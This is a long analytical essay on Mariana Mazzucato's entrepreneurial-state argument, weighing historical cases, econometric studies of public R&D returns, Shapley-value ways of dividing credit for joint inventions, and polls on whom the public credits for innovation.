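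Britain's most ambitious civil projects were Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a design for nuclear power stations. In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had worked in the ministry responsible for aviation, estimated that the two had lost £4.4 billion, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. That was at least 12 times what all British universities were then spending on research and development.

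The reactor is the more informative case, because the Atomic Energy Authority, which designed it, had many of the features Mazzucato praises in NASA, including generous funding, broad independence from politicians and plenty of room to experiment. It did the basic design work itself and used private contractors for construction. Kelsey thinks the main difference was that NASA was racing the Soviet Union, while Britain was trying to beat the United States. A comparison of two agencies can't isolate one cause, but it does show that organising an agency as Mazzucato recommends is not enough to make it succeed.

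Kelsey also found in government records that state engineers strongly influenced the advice ministers received about both projects, while the aircraft industry at first doubted that a supersonic airliner would make money. This complicates Mazzucato's view that public agencies need more technical expertise of their own, although some of the projects' best critics were also government scientists and economists. Concorde also brought few of the wider benefits that might have justified it. A 1971 survey of its suppliers found that most had done fairly ordinary work for it.

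But in the same decades as Concorde and the reactor, the British state's laboratories and grants also produced capacitive touch screens, liquid crystals for displays and monoclonal antibodies. These projects cost far less than Concorde, and foreign companies turned much of the research into products. Britain's record is therefore a much stronger argument for public research than for large state investments in particular products.

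Westlake notes that the American record also includes failures, such as the US Air Force's attempts to develop computer-controlled machine tools in the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that the navy's spending on submarine reactors did not lead to cheap nuclear power everywhere. The second example is weaker than it looks, because the navy's type of reactor, a rival to the British design, became the most common one in the world's power stations.

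Bonaccorsi suggests that military successes may be hard to repeat elsewhere because the armed forces are a single expert customer that can state exactly what it needs. Nobody can write such a specification for an ageing population or city traffic, where the public's behaviour matters as much as the technology, as it does in climate policy. For example, analysts had expected electric cars to sell first as small, cheap city cars, but by 2014 sales of large ones were growing fastest.

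He supports the argument by comparing two European Union bodies. The European Research Council chooses the best scientific proposals, and it succeeded within a few years. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology has to coordinate companies, universities and public laboratories around social problems, and he thought it had barely started. He acknowledges that the two had very different budgets, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the British pattern, in which the state was better at funding research than at organising innovation.

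In *State and Markets* (2024), the economist Diane Coyle accepts that missions can help to coordinate private companies, but warns that the word can hide a lack of clear analysis. In 2022, a British government plan to reduce regional inequality set missions for jobs, health, skills, transport and pride in place. These aims cover most of domestic policy, so calling them missions did little to show which policies would achieve them.

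### Whose interests the state serves

Many of the American agencies in Mazzucato's history were military. The political scientist Linda Weiss, in *America Inc.?* (2014), attributes the country's capacity for innovation to its national security agencies and their pursuit of technological supremacy. She and Mazzucato explain many of the same successes but give different causes. If Weiss is right, a health or energy department could copy DARPA's methods and still lack the sense of threat that sustained DARPA's funding for decades.

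In *World's scariest economist?* (2019), the Marxist economist Michael Roberts accepts Mazzucato's history and adds earlier examples from the two world wars, such as radar and jet aircraft. He doubts that the missions she proposes can succeed while companies are privately owned and produce for profit. He argues that public investment creates useful things but can also reduce private profits, partly through the taxes that pay for it. When profits fell in the 1970s, governments cut this investment, and productivity growth then slowed.

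Other things also changed after the 1970s, so the timing does not prove that the cuts caused the slowdown. The Moon landing and GPS missions succeeded in a capitalist economy. Roberts has a stronger case on aims like ending extreme inequality, which would take money from people with the power to resist.

In *Mariana Mazzucato*, an article for the British socialist group rs21, Mike Haynes calls Mazzucato's programme "progressive state capitalism" and considers it timid compared with her own criticisms. She argues that much of finance is socially useless and that drug companies exploit the public, and Haynes asks why anyone who believes this would settle for better regulation and more public-spirited companies.

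*Against Economic Nationalism*, a *Boston Review* reply to Mazzucato and two colleagues, welcomes their attack on free-market ideology. But it warns that industrial policy without a plan for international cooperation will encourage nationalism and conflict between great powers.

The Trump administration has since taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Mazzucato told the New Statesman (2026) that the president was "taking bits of The Entrepreneurial State" and ignoring others. The stake gives the public a share of any gains, as she recommends, but does not commit the government to the purposes she has in mind.

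None of these critics wants the state to stop funding research. They disagree with Mazzucato when she treats the state's past successes as a reason to trust officials with larger choices, or to expect public and private interests to align once the state takes a stake. A good record in funding research is not evidence that officials can choose directions well. Nor does it settle whether the state should share in the profits, which also depends on what taxpayers already receive and whether anyone could calculate the share.

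Whitley finds even the claim about research ambiguous. He can't tell whether Mazzucato means that radical innovation never happens unless the state takes a leading role, or only that most major technologies have in practice benefited from its help. The history of the iPhone's parts is good evidence for the weaker claim. The stronger one, like Jones's statement that the phone would not have happened without governments, also requires evidence about what companies, universities and charities would have done without the public money.

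## Would the technologies have come without public money?

Jones says the iPhone would not have happened without governments. Testing that claim requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the public money if everything else had stayed the same. Funding records alone can't provide this estimate, especially when agencies choose the projects most likely to succeed.

The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* argues that when an agency subsidises commercial research and picks the most promising proposals, it will tend to pick ones that companies were already inclined to fund. The programme will then have many successes even if its money achieved nothing.

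Suppose an agency funds 100 projects and 40 of them lead to products. Anyone who traces the products back to grants will credit the agency with all 40. Now suppose another 100 projects of the same quality narrowly missed a grant, and 25 of them led to products anyway. The grants then account for about 15 of the 40 products, and the other 25 would have come without them. Most of the difficulty in this research is finding a believable comparison group of unfunded projects.

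### Tracing grants to patents and drugs

The broadest tracing study, *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (Fleming, Greene and colleagues, 2019), covers US patents granted to American inventors since 1926. It counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it directly cited a patent or scientific paper that did. The share of patents that met this definition peaked at 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2% in 2017. Companies accounted for most of the growth since the 1970s.

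Start-ups relied on federal research more than other companies did. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6% of patents held by venture-backed companies cited federally supported work, compared with 21.7% of all corporate patents. This fits Mazzucato's view that venture capitalists invest after the state has paid for the science.

Corporate patents that relied on federal research were also more influential. Those granted in 2010 received an average of 6.33 citations from later patents within five years, against 4.42 for the rest. This may be because federal research leads to better inventions, or because agencies favour fields that are already advancing quickly. A gap remained when Fleming and colleagues compared similar patents, but they acknowledge that they have no counterfactual and can't tell how much private research the federal money displaced. Their rule may count too many patents as reliant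 on federal research, since a single citation is enough, or too few, since it ignores longer chains in which a patent cites a patent that cites a federally funded paper.

In medicine, *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016* (Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues, 2018) reports that NIH helped fund published research associated with all 210 new drugs approved in those years. The research cost more than $100 billion. Unlike the percentages in Mazzucato's pamphlet, this figure comes from a published method that others can check. But because all the drugs had a link to NIH funding, the link can't show which of them needed it.

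Later work by members of the same team compared public and private spending on drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. The two were comparable, according to Medical Xpress' *NIH spent $950M for basic or applied research leading to patents* (2023), with over 80% of the NIH money going to basic science and less than 5% to clinical trials. NIH spent $8.1 billion on clinical trials of these drugs, about 10% of what industry spent, according to Fierce Biotech's *Industry, not NIH, fronts most of the cash for clinical trials*. The state funded the early research, as Mazzucato argues, and companies then paid for most of the testing in patients.

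In 2025, when the Trump administration was proposing to cut NIH's budget by about 40%, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked what such a cut would have done in the past. NIH reviewers score every application, and the agency funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, the economists used scores from 1980 to 2007 to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of grants, then looked for links between those grants and later drugs. They assumed that every NIH institute would have lost the same share.

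Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* gives the results for the 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. Set beside the earlier study, they show how much depends on the rule for linking a drug to NIH:

| Rule | Drugs that meet it |
|---|---|
| A patent on the drug acknowledges a grant that the cut would have removed | 14 of 557 (2.5%) |
| A patent on the drug acknowledges any NIH grant | 40 of 557 (7%) |
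| The drug has strong links to research that the cut would have removed | 65 of 557 (12%) |
| The drug has at least one citation to research that the cut would have removed | 286 of 557 (51%) |
| NIH helped fund published research associated with the drug (Cleary and colleagues) | 210 of 210 (100%) |

The 51% figure does not mean that half the drugs would be missing. A drug patent can cite many papers, and its inventors might have managed without one of them, or another funder might have paid for the work. The more useful finding is that drugs linked to the low-ranked grants were no less valuable than the others, so a smaller budget would have removed useful research too.

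### Near-misses in grant competitions

Researchers can use the same ranking of applications to estimate what would have happened without public money. An application that just made the cut-off is usually about as good as one that just missed it, so if their later results differ, the money is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, applied the idea to whole areas of research, because the benefits of basic research spread far beyond the laboratory that wins the grant. They defined an area as one disease, one scientific approach and one year, which gave them 14,085 areas between 1980 and 2005. They looked at the 25 applications just above and the 25 just below each institute's cut-off. If chance decided those cases, each area would win grants for about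 half of its applications in that group. An area with six such applications should win three grants. If it wins five, it has a windfall of two, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size.

Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH grants for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. They counted all company patents related to the area, including those that didn't cite NIH research, so the total would not have risen if the grants had only replaced private work. More than half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for, which is the kind of unpredictable benefit that Nelson described.

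The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents, although a less strict comparison of funding changes within areas gives a similar and more precise result. Few of the patents were closely related to finished medicines. It took about $125 million of NIH money to produce one additional patent on a drug that had reached late-stage trials or the market. The study also can't show what would happen if NIH did not exist, because it measures the effect of small changes in funding, and an area that loses its weakest grants still has its strongest ones.

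The best evidence on SBIR, one of the programmes Mazzucato praises, also comes from comparing applicants that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, made this comparison using the Department of Energy's rankings of small firms that applied for grants. A first-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in Howell's 2014 draft. It also increased patenting and revenue. The effects were larger for firms that were short of money, and Howell found little sign that investors were simply taking the award as evidence of a firm's quality.

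In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that the larger second-stage grants had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, and that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for a second-stage grant. Public money made the most difference at the start, as one would expect from Mazzucato's argument about early risk. The results offer less support for continuing to fund a firm as it gets closer to the market.

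Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion about SBIR, finding that the grants replaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar and had no effect on employment. But these companies were listed on the stock market and could raise money elsewhere. A start-up with no money has no research spending of its own for a grant to replace.

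Wallsten measured research spending, while Howell measured venture capital, patents and revenue. Wallsten had no ranking of applicants that narrowly missed a grant, so the result depends on a statistical model of how companies win grants. Howell's evidence is stronger but covers only energy firms. Both findings could be right, in which case SBIR does more good when it funds firms that have no other source of money.

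Earlier research had not settled whether public research spending adds to private spending or replaces it. David, Hall and Toole (1999) surveyed 35 years of studies and called the findings "ambivalent". Some disagreement remains despite better methods. The slides for *The causal effects of R&D grants* cite a 2014 near-miss study by Bronzini and Iachini that found no effect in one region, but Santoleri et al., in *The effects of R&D grants*, found sizeable benefits across a much wider range of places and industries. Firms that received only an official mark of quality, without any money, did no better than before, which supports Howell's view that the cash made the difference.

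Near-miss studies can mismeasure a grant's benefit because the grant can also affect the firms that fail to get one. The comparison understates the benefit if a losing firm learns from the winner's research, and overstates it if the winner hires away the losing firm's engineers. *Small Grants* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2021) describes how Myers and Lanahan avoided part of this problem. Some American states automatically top up federal SBIR grants, so firms there received more money for reasons unrelated to their quality. Myers and Lanahan found large benefits to other firms.

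### Wars, rivals and military budgets

Larger changes in funding require a different comparison. Economists look for events that sent money to certain industries or places for reasons other than their economic prospects, as military events often do.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and companies in France. They used predicted changes in defence research to separate the effect of public money from governments' tendency to support industries that are already doing well. In the 2019 working paper, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company, an effect known as crowding in.

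The amount of private money this brings in depends on how much companies were already spending. If the government pays for $1 billion of research in an industry and companies pay for $4 billion, another $100 million of public money would bring in $200 million to $240 million of private money. A possible weakness is that a military build-up also brings orders for equipment, which could encourage companies to do more research even without the research contracts.

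*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) examined every invention funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that Vannevar Bush directed during the Second World War. Clusters of high-technology companies formed in the places and technologies that received more of its money, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies the agency had funded.

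This is the best quantitative evidence that a government can change the direction of technology. It is weaker evidence on whether the new direction was better, since nobody knows what the same scientists would otherwise have worked on. The agency also favoured strong laboratories, some of which would probably have grown anyway, and the war changed those places in many other ways.

*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines what happened after the American military stopped funding much of its university research in the 1970s. It found that universities lost scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Many young scientists who had depended on military money moved to industry, and some patented more. Even so, science-based innovation fell in the affected fields, and the American lead in them shrank. Other funders evidently did not replace everything the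 military had paid for. But Congress was also cutting NASA's budget in the same period, so the effect of the military's withdrawal is hard to isolate.

Smaller cuts have had similar effects. Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), followed researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suddenly lost federal funding. These researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies, but they patented more. An increase in patents can therefore mean that research is becoming less open rather than growing, which is a reason for caution about every study that measures the benefits of public research in patents.

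Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found that NASA's contracts increased output, employment and investment in space-related industries. The wider economic effects were modest, although the space race should have been a good opportunity to find large benefits. They studied American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992, using declassified CIA documents to identify the technologies that mattered for space and the counties and industries that had specialised in them before the race began. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the economic outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

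This is a problem for anyone who uses the Moon landing as a model for economic policy, as Mazzucato does in *Mission Economy*. But the study covers only manufacturing, and comparisons between counties tend to miss any benefit that reached all of them equally. Better weather forecasts from satellites, for example, would help farmers everywhere without making one county's factories grow faster than another's.

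### Federal budgets and productivity

Each of these studies covers one programme or period, and Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, warns that a single programme may not represent public research in general. Studying the whole economy instead captures benefits wherever they appear but makes it harder to be sure what caused them.

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, latest version December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined the research budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, NIH and NSF from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 significant changes and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus, because economic conditions could themselves explain what happened next. Most of the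 others had long-term aims, such as reaching the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

They then measured productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. After an increase in non-defence research, productivity did not change for several years and then rose slowly. A budget increase large enough to add 1% to the government's accumulated stock of research raised productivity by about 0.2% after 15 years. The number of valuable patents rose first, as one would expect if research was the cause.

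On the main estimate, an extra dollar in the stock of non-defence research adds $1.71 to national output each year, although the stock loses about 16% of its value annually as knowledge goes out of date. Across the reliable estimates, the return is between 140% and 210%. For comparison, Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an earlier study that put the return to society from private research at 55%. They conclude that government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

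This partly answers Kealey, who argued that public science can't have mattered much because long-run growth stayed near 2% after governments began to pay for it. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that government research added about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth between 1947 and 1969, when its effect was largest. Such a contribution is very valuable over several decades, but it would be easy to miss in a chart of growth that also reflects wars and recessions.

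The size of the return is much less certain than the finding that there was one. Much of the precision comes from the space race, when the budget changes were largest. Without NASA, the estimated return is 160%, but the plausible range widens to between 62% and 401%. When defence and non-defence research are also separated, the range without NASA includes zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens also accept that, because the country was building its motorways during the space race, they may have credited research with some of the benefit of the roads.

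Their results for NASA are also hard to reconcile with those of Kantor and Whalley. When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only NASA's budget changes, productivity rose by about as much as in their main estimate, but the rise came later. The benefits may have spread well beyond the factories Kantor and Whalley studied, or something else may have raised productivity after the space race. Until somebody works out which explanation is right, the estimated return of 140% to 210% is evidence that public research paid off well, but not a precise measurement.

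Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable effect of defence research on productivity. For each extra dollar of the government's defence research stock, private research rose by up to 85 cents after about five years, much as Moretti and colleagues would predict, but it later fell by a similar amount. For non-defence research, private research never rose by more than 20 cents for each extra dollar. Public research therefore seems to have drawn in some private money, but most of its benefit came from the research itself.

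Some of the benefit also went abroad. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (2026), De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues estimate that the worldwide return to American non-defence research is about twice the domestic return. By their rough calculation, the United States captures half of the productivity gains it pays for. The gains abroad were concentrated in countries outside the OECD.

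### Which of Mazzucato's claims the results support

Mazzucato's claim that public money paid for important foundations of later technology is well supported. Studies using different methods find that innovation increases after public funding rises, and studies of cuts find that other funders do not fully replace the lost money. The main exception is Wallsten's result, which concerns companies that already had access to finance. The evidence is hard to reconcile with Kealey's view that private funders would have supplied the science anyway.

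Some evidence also supports the claim that the state invests before private investors are willing to. NIH pays mainly for early research, and the first-stage grants Howell studied helped firms attract venture capital they would not otherwise have raised. Howell's finding is better evidence than the mere fact that public money came first, because it shows that the grants changed what investors did later.

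The results provide much weaker evidence on whether officials choose good directions. The wartime study shows that a government can move invention towards its own priorities, and many of the budget increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied served a specific mission. But NIH grants often led to patents for diseases other than the ones they were meant for, which fits Mingardi's account of valuable by-products at least as well as Mazzucato's account of deliberate direction. A high average return to research can come from letting scientists follow promising ideas.

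The uncertain result for defence research matters because many of Mazzucato's best examples, including GPS and the internet, were military projects, and the high returns to civilian research can't be used to defend them. The result doesn't refute those examples either, because Fieldhouse and Mertens followed the effects for only 15 years, and military technology can take longer to reach the public. The Pentagon began developing GPS in the 1970s, and Apple did not put it in a phone until 2008.

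### Why an average cannot settle a single case

In the example of the 100 funded projects, the grants were responsible for about 15 of the 40 products, but the comparison can't identify which 15. The records would look the same for a touch screen that would have come anyway and one that needed the grant. The estimate from Azoulay and colleagues has the same limit, since 2.7 extra patents for each $10 million applies to a research area, not to any one invention. Patents also vary widely in value, so a high average return could come from a few enormous successes among many grants that changed little.

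Public money may also bring a technology sooner. Suppose private companies have a 10% chance each year of developing a certain technology, and public research raises the chance to 20%. The average wait falls from ten years to five. If the technology is worth $1 billion a year to its users, the public research gains them about $5 billion on average, before subtracting the cost of the research. This benefit is large, but much smaller than the value of the technology over its whole life, which people tend to imagine when they hear that the state made it possible.

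The statistical studies can't easily distinguish a technology that public money sped up from one that would never have come without it. If productivity is higher 15 years after a budget increase, companies might have reached the same point on their own by year 20 or 25. That result would be consistent with both of Whitley's readings of Mazzucato, that the state is always needed or that it has usually helped.

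The history of a technology sometimes gives better clues. Hoffmann-La Roche developed the twisted nematic display cell at almost the same time as Kent State, so the cell would probably have appeared about when it did without the university. Giant magnetoresistance, the effect used in hard drives, also had two independent discoverers, but governments funded both. This shows that neither grant was essential, but not that a company would have made the discovery.

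GPS is probably the strongest case for the state. Russia, China and the European Union later built their own satellite positioning systems with public money, which suggests that private investors would not have paid for the first one. This is not conclusive, because the American signal was already free, so a private competitor would have struggled to charge for another.

The basic idea of multi-touch did not depend on the federal grants to Westerman and Elias, because Bell Labs had made a multi-touch screen before they began their work at Delaware. But Apple bought the Delaware technology, and without it the company would have had to develop its own version or find another supplier. The iPhone might have come out a year or two later, or on time with a worse screen. We can't tell which from the average return to public research, however well it is measured.

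## How credit for a joint invention can be divided

Even if people knew exactly what would have happened without public money, they would still disagree about credit, partly because the word has several meanings. It can mean causal contribution (the difference somebody made to the result), public recognition, or a claim to payment. Mazzucato uses all three meanings when she argues that the state contributed more than people realise and should therefore get more of the money.

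In practice, contributing to an invention, being recognized for it and having a claim on its profits often don't go together. The display industry adopted the transistors that Walter Spear and Peter LeComber developed in Dundee, yet few phone owners have heard of either man. The Small Business Administration publicly takes credit for helping Apple, although the government got no share of the gain when the fund sold its stake. Somebody who bought Apple shares from another investor in 2006 contributed almost nothing to the iPhone but had a claim on its profits. A supplier that sold Apple an indispensable part at an agreed price has no such claim, because Apple has already paid for the part.

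An argument that contributors should be paid requires a premise beyond the fact that they contributed, such as that they deserve a reward and have not yet received it. It also requires a way to measure their contribution.

### Rules for dividing a joint product

Suppose a product needs both public research and a firm, and is worth 100, counting its users' gains as well as the company's profit. Removing either contribution would lose the full 100, so each party can claim to have added 100, and the two claims total 200. Several parties can truthfully say "It would not exist without us", so this claim doesn't help divide the total between them.

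Dividing credit by money spent avoids the double counting but rewards waste. If the public laboratory spent 10 and the firm 40, the laboratory gets 20% of the credit. If the firm had wasted another 50 developing the same product, the laboratory's share would have been 10%. The rule also gives almost no credit to ideas that cost little to develop, such as the mathematics behind signal compression.

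Another method is to add the contributors one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. The result depends on the order. If public research is added first, it gets no credit, because there is no firm to turn it into a product, and the firm then gets the full 100. Reversing the order gives all the credit to public research.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953. His rule, the Shapley value, gives each contributor the average of what it adds across every possible order. Two indispensable contributors can be ordered in two ways, and each adds 100 in one order and 0 in the other, so each gets 50. The shares always add up to the total, and anyone who makes no difference in any order gets nothing.

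If a second firm could have done the first firm's job, the three parties can join in six orders. Public research completes the product whenever at least one firm has already joined, which happens in four of the six orders, so it gets 66.7. Each firm completes the product only when it joins right after public research and before the other firm, which happens in one order, so it gets 16.7. If instead a private laboratory could have replaced the public one, the same calculation gives the firm the larger share.

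| Who could be replaced | Public research | The firm | The possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | None |
| The firm, by a second firm | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Public research, by a private laboratory | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

Effort and spending are the same in every row, and the division changes only because a different party becomes replaceable. With nine interchangeable firms, public research would get 90. GPS looks somewhat like this, since many companies could make receivers but probably none would have paid for the satellites. Multi-touch is closer to the last row, because Bell Labs had built a multi-touch screen before the federal grants to Delaware.

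The Shapley value gives 16.7 to a replacement that did nothing, which is odd for a measure of who caused the product. Leaving out the idle replacement returns the division to 50 each, but that division no longer reflects that somebody could have stepped in. Real bargaining could produce a third division, because two firms competing for the same public research might bid until they kept almost none of the gain, leaving nearly 100 for the public.

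The shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. If DARPA and NSF each supplied an indispensable piece of research and count separately, they get 33.3 each, and the public total rises from 50 to 66.7. If one government and 11 private suppliers are all indispensable, the government gets 8.3. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the US government is one contributor or several, or whether Apple's suppliers are part of Apple, so an advocate for either side could choose a list of contributors that supports their conclusion.

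### If the product would have come later

These examples assume that without public research, or something to replace it, the product would never have existed. Suppose instead that the firm would have developed the product alone, ten years later. People generally value a benefit now above the same benefit in the future, and economists account for this with a discount rate. At 5% a year, a product worth 100 on the day it appears is worth 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 61.4, today if it appears ten years from now. Public research therefore added about 38.6 of the 100.

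The answer is sensitive to the discount rate. Public money added about 18 of every 100 at a 2% rate, and about 61 at 10%. The length of the delay matters even more, and is usually the least certain number. If the iPhone would have come one or two years later without the touch technology from Delaware, that technology added between 5 and 9 of every 100 at a 5% rate. Because the iPhone earned so much, even that share is a great deal of money.

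The firm's contribution by this test is 100, not the 61.4 left after subtracting the public contribution of 38.6, because without the firm there would be no product at any date. The Shapley value gives the firm the 61.4 it could have produced alone and splits the other 38.6 equally, so the firm receives 80.7 and public research receives 19.3.

### Reward in proportion to contribution

Lazonick and Mazzucato define fairness as rewards in proportion to "productive contributions", but they do not choose among these rules. Comparing what would be lost without each party and using the Shapley value are both reasonable readings of "in proportion to contribution", yet they give the public quite different shares. In the example with the ten-year delay, the first gives the public about 28% (38.6 out of 138.6) and the second gives it 19%.

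Their picture of innovation as a rising curve, to which a late investor adds only a thin slice, suggests measuring each contribution by the size of its slice. But suppose a company has spent nine tenths of the money it needs and will collapse without one last investor. That investor's slice is thin, yet without it the earlier spending would produce nothing. A good reply is that late investors are easy to replace, because others come forward once success is in sight. That may often be true, but the case against the late investor then requires evidence that others were waiting, which the curve does not provide.

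Lazonick and Mazzucato also count workers as contributors, because innovation depends on effort beyond what their jobs require, often made in the hope of a longer career with the company. If workers as a group are as indispensable as the firm's shareholders and taxpayer-funded research, the Shapley value gives each of the three a third of the credit. Counting workers therefore reduces the shares of both taxpayers and shareholders.

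Even when credit is divided fairly, dividing the money in the same proportions can discourage firms from developing public research. Suppose the public and a firm deserve equal credit for a product worth 100, after the public spends 10 on research and the firm spends 70 on development. If they split the 100 equally, the firm gets 50 and loses 20, so it would refuse to start. If each side first recovers its costs and they split the remaining 20, the public gets 20 and the firm gets 80, four times as much, although their contributions are still equal. For companies to keep developing public research, they have to receive enough to cover their costs, including those of the projects that fail.

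Mingardi quotes the economic historian Price Fishback, who would credit the people who did the research rather than the state or the company. Fishback says the military's role in the internet was "clearly sufficient" to develop the early technologies but "arguably" not necessary. If another funder could have replaced the Pentagon but nobody could have replaced the researchers, the example supports his view, because the researchers get 66.7 and each funder gets 16.7.

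But researchers are often replaceable too. Paul Baran and Donald Davies came up with packet switching independently, as Fert and Grünberg did with giant magnetoresistance. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. Fishback's view works better as a view about recognition. People reasonably admire the person who solved the problem more than the office that funded the work, even if someone else might have solved it. This is a reason to give researchers the Nobel Prize, but not to give them, or the companies that use their work, the taxpayers' share of the money.

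Mingardi's complaint that civilian technologies were by-products of military spending also concerns recognition more than contribution. A funder's intentions affect how much praise it deserves for foresight, but not whether the product would have existed without its money.

### Inherited knowledge

All of these divisions leave out earlier contributors. A phone also depends on calculus, electromagnetism and centuries of work on metals and glass, mostly by people who are now dead.

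Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, applied this idea to income in a 2000 essay for *Boston Review*. Average incomes in rich countries are many times those in poor ones, and Simon doubted that people in rich countries earned more because they worked harder. He attributed at least 90% of income in countries such as the United States to what he called social capital, mainly shared knowledge and institutions. He wrote that one could defend a flat income tax of 90% on moral grounds, although he went on to discuss a rate of 70% for the United States.

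Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly made a similar argument in their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They drew on Robert Solow's 1957 estimate that technical change explained about seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. People living today inherited most of the knowledge behind such growth without earning it, so Alperovitz and Daly conclude that nobody deserves to keep most of the income that knowledge produces.

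Simon's figure double counts in the same way as the claims that added up to 200. A worker who could earn 10 in a poor country and 100 in a rich one would lose 90 without the rich society, but all 100 would disappear if the worker stayed at home. The Shapley value gives the worker 55 and society 45, which is still a large share for society but only half of what Simon claimed. Solow's estimate has a different weakness, because it covers all growth that more machinery per worker could not explain, including the results of better education and of companies' own research.

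It is also hard to use inherited knowledge to explain why one company should get less, since Nokia inherited the same physics as Apple. A defender of profits can say that the inheritance was free to all and that Apple's profit rewards what Apple added. Alperovitz and Daly can reply that market prices don't separate the addition from the inheritance, so a company that makes a small but decisive improvement may collect far more than the improvement contributed.

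The argument from inherited knowledge reduces public agencies' share of the credit as well as Apple's, because the agencies also built on earlier work. This weakens its support for Mazzucato's case. Much of that knowledge, such as Gauss's mathematics, belongs as much to people in other countries as to American taxpayers. Inherited knowledge is a reason to tax high incomes of every kind and spread the proceeds widely, which is closer to what Westlake and Liebreich prefer than to a royalty for the agency that funded the latest step.

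Citizenship can also be grounds for a claim to payment. Papaioannou (2020), in *Reflections on the entrepreneurial state, innovation and social justice*, largely accepts that states have taken the early risks, but objects that Mazzucato and her allies neither define the state nor explain what makes its risk-taking legitimate. He argues that a democratic state gets its authority from its people, so they should help decide which risks it takes, and the results should meet standards of fairness. Without such participation and fairness, missions could become an instrument of authoritarian governments.

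This avoids much of the trouble with measuring contributions. An authoritarian government and a democratic one could contribute equally to the same discovery by funding it, but only the democratic one would have its citizens' authority to risk their money and decide what to do with the gain. However, democratic approval alone doesn't determine how large the share should be. Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, under which inventors generally owe no share of their earnings. By a purely procedural standard, American taxpayers have agreed to these terms through their representatives, even if they could have had better ones.

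### Whom the public credits

Mazzucato believes that companies get the recognition for work the state paid for. Polls only partly support this. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,111 American adults in October 2025 how much different institutions contribute to the country's scientific achievements. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) breaks the answers down by party, including people who lean towards one. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit".

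| Institution | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges and universities | 58% | 46% | 71% |
| Private companies | 49% | 56% | 45% |
| Federal agencies | 39% | 35% | 44% |
| Charitable foundations | 31% | 27% | 36% |

In the poll, companies come out ten points ahead of federal agencies. But universities come out ahead of both, and the federal government pays for much of university research. Americans seem to credit the people who do the research more than whoever funds it, as Fishback would. They also value government investment in research, which 84% called worthwhile and 61% called essential for scientific progress, while 37% thought private investment would be enough.

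The share who call government investment essential has hardly moved since 2009, when it was 60%, although the earlier surveys were done by telephone and recorded more people as unsure. Mazzucato's book came out in 2013, so neither the book nor the debate about it seems to have changed many minds on this question. Opinion differs much more by party, with 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans calling the investment essential in Kennedy and Kikuchi's figures.

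Companies may get more of the recognition for products than for scientific achievements. In a 2013 poll for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, 66% of Americans said private investment was more important than government investment for technological innovation (Ekins 2013, *Majority of Americans Fail to See Link between Taxes and Investment*). If people credit universities with the science and companies with the innovation, they are not obviously wrong, since companies usually do turn inventions into products. But the two polls used different questions 12 years apart, so they can't establish that people divide the credit this way.

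People also recognise public research when a survey question mentions it. In 2022 Research!America, which campaigns for medical research funding, asked how important publicly funded research had been to the development of COVID-19 vaccines. About 80% said it had been very or somewhat important, though Research!America did not ask them to compare it with the work of companies such as Pfizer. People recall much less without prompting. In Research!America's January 2026 poll, only about half could name any institution, company or organisation that carries out medical research. Their answers included Pfizer, as well as NIH and the Mayo Clinic.

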